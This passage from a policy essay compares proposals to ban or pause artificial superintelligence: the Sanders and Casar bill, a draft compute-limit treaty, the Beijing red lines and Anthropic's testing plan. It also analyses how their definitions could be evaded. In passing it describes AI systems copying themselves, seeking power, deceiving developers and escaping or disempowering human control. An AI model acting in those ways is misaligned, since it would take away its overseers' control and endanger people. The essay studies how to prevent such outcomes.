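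Some employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind support the bill, but Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, considers it unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress. Roll Call reports that the Alliance for Secure AI, a campaign group, praised the sponsors for taking the risk seriously but wanted "a more measured approach".

### A treaty that limits computing power

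The most detailed proposal is *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which accompanies Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The draft defines superintelligence as AI so capable that "it could plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". Inspectors could not safely test whether an AI has that capability, so the draft relies on limits they can check.

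The treaty's members would ban any training run above 10^24 operations, and any further training of an existing model above 10^23. Developers would report runs between 10^22 and 10^24 in advance to a new international agency, which would normally have 30 days to object. Smaller runs would need no permission. The treaty would presume that anyone who broke these limits without authorisation was trying to build superintelligence, so prosecutors would not have to prove intent, which is often the hardest part of applying a purpose test such as the Chemical Weapons Convention's general purpose criterion.

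The agency would also monitor chips. Any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which together cost around $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared facility open to inspection. At full speed, 16 H100s need about a week to perform 10^22 operations and about two years to perform 10^24. Someone with an undeclared cluster just below the limit could therefore break the training ban only very slowly.

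The drafters know that better methods would weaken a fixed limit. If methods improve sixfold a year, as Ho and colleagues estimate, a capability that takes 10^26 operations today would take 10^24 in a little over two and a half years. At a threefold rate, the same reduction would take just over four years. The treaty would therefore restrict research into more efficient training, better AI chips and kinds of AI other than machine learning. It would also restrict research into spreading training across many small sites, which inspectors would struggle to find.

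This part of the treaty would affect far more people than the limit on large training runs. Much ordinary research makes AI more efficient, and it can be hard to tell in advance which results will matter. The 2015 American draft on "intrusion software" had a similar problem with security research. The treaty's drafters cite American controls on encryption as a precedent for restricting research, but that precedent is discouraging because foreign developers produced hundreds of encryption products while the controls were in force.

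The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Soares leads, published a related plan, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). It proposes the same limits on training but would begin with a council of only two members, the United States and China. Two governments could change the rules more quickly than a large conference could, but either could also block a change, as Russia has done in the Wassenaar Arrangement.

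### Red lines, testing and waiting periods

Other proposals cover several abilities or uses. In March 2024 a group of Chinese and Western scientists, including Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao, met in Beijing and agreed on five "red lines". One was that no AI system should be able to "copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance". The others concerned seeking power, helping to develop weapons, carrying out serious cyberattacks and deceiving developers or regulators. In September 2025 a larger group of scientists and public figures urged governments to agree on international red lines by the end of 2026. A year later President Trump told the UN General Assembly that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI.

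The Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, published its *AI Threat Prevention Act* on 4 December 2026. The proposal would require independent safety tests before companies used or deployed systems that could enable cyberattacks, help build chemical or biological weapons, or evade human control. It would ban "the most dangerous ones outright". How well that ban held would depend on who decided which systems were the most dangerous, and whether they could decide before anyone obtained a copy of them.

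Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, prefers testing and delay to a ban. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) outlines a law that would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside AI companies and let the government block risky training. A company would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that established companies would shape the rules to their advantage.

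The waiting period could noticeably slow development. If a company needs six months to build each new generation of model with the help of the last, a 90-day wait would raise that to about nine months, so four generations would take three years instead of two. But the law would have to define "much stronger". If officials compared each model only with the one before it, a series of small improvements might never trigger a wait. They could prevent this by comparing each model with the last one that triggered a wait.

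Members of Congress have proposed similar systems. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three bills that would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, have advanced models tested and let the government block dangerous ones. One of them, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, would require approval before any advanced model's release. Under a licensing system, officials look at each model before release, so the law doesn't have to describe every dangerous ability in advance.

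The table compares four of the proposals.

| Proposal | What it prohibits | How it defines this | Who updates the rule | Near-equivalents | Developers abroad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sanders and Casar bill | Superintelligence and, during the pause, work on systems trained with 10^25 or more operations | Beats people in most domains, or could disempower humanity | Congress for the law, the new department for safety rules | "Precursor characteristics", such as self-modification | Export controls and negotiations |
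| Draft treaty | Superintelligence and training above 10^24 operations | Able to destroy humanity, with a presumption against anyone who breaks the limits | The agency's head at once, then its council within 30 days | Reports on smaller runs, and limits on research | No AI chips for non-members |
| Beijing red lines | Five abilities or kinds of behaviour | Short descriptions in words | Governments, if they adopt the red lines | New systems of similar ability count as copies | All countries, if governments agree |
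| Amodei's plan | No fixed list, but officials could block risky training | Risk assessments and outside tests | Officials, as they review models | Officials judge each frontier model | Mainly companies that do business in the United States |

The treaty's limits could be updated far faster than the older controls. The agency's head could change a limit immediately if waiting would create a security risk, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it. By the same calculation as for veltrine, if developers needed three months to find a way around a limit and the agency responded within a week, the gap would be open about 7 per cent of the time. The agency would still have to notice the gap first. The drafters acknowledge that governments may hesitate to give technical experts so much power.

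### How one definition could erode

The main test in the Sanders and Casar bill is whether a system beats human performance in most domains or tasks. This test is short enough to check against all four forms of erosion.

The test could change in scope before anyone tried to avoid it, because "human performance" can mean very different things. Models already beat a typical adult on many written tests, and most experts on some, as o3 did in virology. If the department compared models with ordinary adults, the ban might soon cover many commercial products, but if it compared them with the best expert in every field, it might permit a system that was already dangerous. People also use AI in their work, so the department would have to decide whether the human in the comparison could use it.

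The word "most" creates a limit like the 30 per cent in the veltrine entry. If officials chose 100 kinds of task, a model that beat people at 51 of them would be illegal, while one that beat them at 49 would be legal. The legal model could be more dangerous if its 49 tasks included hacking and AI research and the other model's 51 were mostly harmless. Reformulation could also be unintentional, because AI models are naturally uneven in their abilities. A company that simply built what its customers wanted could end up with a model below the limit.

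People may be able to replace a banned AI system with several legal ones that together do what the bill forbids. Officials could test the combinations people actually use, but new software would keep making new ones possible.

The sponsors have anticipated some of these problems. The precursor characteristics work a little like a family listing, because they cover systems that resemble the banned one. The phrase "can easily be modified" in the sponsors' first summary resembles the recoverability test for chemical mixtures, and would cover a model that needed only minor changes to become a banned system. The bill's second definition, about disempowering humanity, could cover a model below human level in most fields but extremely dangerous in a few. Each addition makes the law harder to avoid but less predictable for companies, as happened with broader controls on precursors.

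Under the first summary, the new agency would also supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to carry out unauthorised cyberattacks. Moonshot's limited success in removing hacking skill from Kimi K3.1 Pro suggests removing them would be difficult.

The bill does less to stop development from moving abroad. A developer in another country could build a system that the bill forbids, and Americans might be able to download it. An American company that ran the system for its customers would break the ban on deployment, but officials would find it much harder to trace individuals who ran their own copies.

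### Whether a capability ban acts too late

Critics also object that definitions based on ability or outcome may apply too late. Officials can't confirm that a system beats people in most domains until it exists, and by then its developer may have copied it, used it to improve other models or lost control of it. *If Anyone Builds It* defends compute limits for the same reason. It argues that limiting capabilities would be preferable, but that nobody can confidently predict before training what a new AI will be able to do.

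A late response matters more here than in most of the older cases. If the Precursor Board lists a substitute for veltrine six months late, drug makers can use it for those six months, and then the Board catches up. Supporters of a superintelligence ban believe that a single failure could be permanent. A methamphetamine control that worked 93 per cent of the time would be the most successful in the record, but a superintelligence ban that worked that often would be a failure by their standard.

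Intervening early means blocking systems that might have been harmless. *Anthropic's AI Bill* (Tech Times UK, October 2026) reported that Anthropic had shown lawmakers a draft bill that would limit government action to imminent, catastrophic risks such as cyberattacks or biological weapons. This narrow trigger protects companies from arbitrary decisions, but critics said the draft let technology companies dictate "acceptable body counts". Amodei's plan from the following month would let officials intervene earlier, during training.

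A pause based on training compute also acts early, but it has the weaknesses of any compute limit. It would stop medical and scientific models trained with more than 10^25 operations, whatever they could do. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 were already below 10^26, so another tenfold gain in efficiency could put the most capable new models below the limit.

The treaty combines compute limits with tests, since the agency could pause a training run within the compute limit if monitoring showed worrying abilities. This seems stronger than a capability definition alone, but still depends on the quality of the tests.

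### Developers in other countries

Relocation should be harder for frontier AI than for drugs. American police once found more than 20,000 methamphetamine laboratories in a year, whereas perhaps a dozen companies worldwide can train a model close to the frontier, and a government could find them all without informants. These companies need thousands of specialised chips, most of which come from a few manufacturers. The strongest public models come from three American companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

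However, followers are close behind. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the best open-weight models were about a year behind the best closed ones. In 2025, using different methods, it estimated an average gap of about three months. The best open-weight models are now Chinese and still some months behind. Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) ranks Kimi K3.1 Pro first among them on a broad index of AI progress.

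Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If China paused too but nobody enforced the agreement elsewhere, they thought the next developer would need a couple of years. Both estimates are for catching up with the leaders, and superintelligence could still be far beyond that point.

The lag may also understate what an American pause would achieve. Followers can copy published methods and train their models on the output of stronger ones. They would lose some of that help if the leaders stopped, so the last part of the gap might take longer to close than the first. But investors and researchers might move to companies that were still allowed to work, with far more money at stake than RSA had when it opened its Australian subsidiary.

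China's public statements are more favourable to limits than they used to be. In November 2024, President Xi and President Biden agreed that people, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. The agreement covers only that use and includes no inspections. In November 2026, an essay in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. That month, China's economic planning agency said the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems. None of this commits China to stop training stronger models, and Chinese companies keep releasing theirs for anyone to download.

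The American position may be the larger obstacle. During the week of Xi's state visit in September 2026, Trump said "whoever wins superintelligence wins" and that the United States would stay ahead, according to Roll Call. Sanders urged Trump to negotiate a ban with Xi, and Representative Ro Khanna called for an agreement with China on basic inspections and safety standards. Casar said some people in the technology industry object to a mandatory American pause without an international agreement.

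If both countries agreed, they could put strong pressure on everyone else. The treaty would deny AI chips to non-members, much as the Montreal Protocol cut non-members off from trade in ozone-depleting chemicals. Most countries can't make advanced chips, so they would gain little by staying out. The same threat would be much weaker against China, which has its own chip industry and rejected most of the American chips offered in 2026.

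### What arms control suggests

Supporters of a treaty often point to limits on weapons. Nicholas Emery-Xu, Richard Jordan and Robert Trager examine these comparisons in *International Governance of Advancing Artificial Intelligence* and find no clear case in which major powers restricted a powerful military technology that lacked a ready substitute.

The best-known agreements fit this pattern fairly well. Countries that gave up chemical weapons often had nuclear weapons or modern air forces. The United States and the Soviet Union destroyed their medium-range land-based missiles under a 1987 treaty but kept similar missiles on ships and aircraft. They also agreed in 1974 to limit underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, when both were already moving towards smaller and more accurate warheads.

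If Anyone Builds It correctly cites the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, under which the naval powers scrapped dozens of large warships, as evidence that countries will accept limits below what they already have. The treaty restrained battleship building for over a decade, but it also shows how a numerical limit erodes. It limited cruisers to 10,000 tons, and navies then built many of almost exactly that size. Japan announced in 1934 that it would withdraw, and the limits lapsed two years later.

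The START treaty of 1991 is a harder case for the sceptics, because nothing could replace nuclear warheads. The United States and the Soviet Union each agreed to cut more than 4,000 warheads, but each could keep up to 6,000, enough to destroy the other. They gave up only surplus weapons, whereas a ban on superintelligence would not allow either side to have even one system.

Only a few military technologies have been as important as nuclear weapons, so the lack of a precedent does not show that an agreement is impossible. Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager also see a strong precedent for stopping a technology from spreading while setting norms for its use. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has probably kept the number of nuclear states down, although India, Pakistan and Israel never joined and North Korea left. A similar agreement on AI would let the leading countries keep their most advanced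 systems, which supporters of a full ban want to prevent.

Much of the disagreement is about whether the builder of a superintelligence could control it. If Trump is right that its owner wins, it would be a decisive weapon without a substitute, and the historical pattern suggests that no great power would give it up. Scher and colleagues believe that nobody would control it. In that case, a country that didn't build it would give up nothing it could use, and each government would have a selfish reason to stop. The situation would be more like protecting the ozone layer than an arms race. But governments would have to believe this before anyone builds a superintelligence, and their evidence comes from weaker systems.

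Governments that wanted a ban would still need to check that the others were complying. Scher and colleagues think they could, because frontier training needs many expensive chips and intelligence agencies probably know where the large data centres are. Nuclear inspectors already monitor more than 700 facilities with some 1,400 cameras, according to *If Anyone Builds It*.

Smuggling is a reason to doubt that the treaty's limit would hold. A thousand H100s running at 40 per cent of full speed could perform 10^24 operations in about a month, so less than 1 per cent of the chips that Grunewald and Fist think smugglers brought into China in 2024 would be enough to break the limit. But those smugglers were evading only American controls, and under a treaty that China supported, they would also have to hide the chips from the Chinese government.

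Inspectors would also have to determine what declared chips were being used for. The drafters suggest slowing the connections between chips, which would let a data centre run existing models but make training difficult. But DeepSeek partly overcame a milder version of this restriction, and newer training methods look more like ordinary use, so training has become harder to distinguish from running a model.

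A ban on training would leave people free to use existing models, including for AI research. When the drafters wrote their notes in August 2025, they did not think existing models could contribute much to building a superintelligence. A year later, by Anthropic's estimate, Claude was leading 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development under human supervision. Inspectors would now have to monitor how companies use their models as well as how they train them, and the drafters consider monitoring use much harder.
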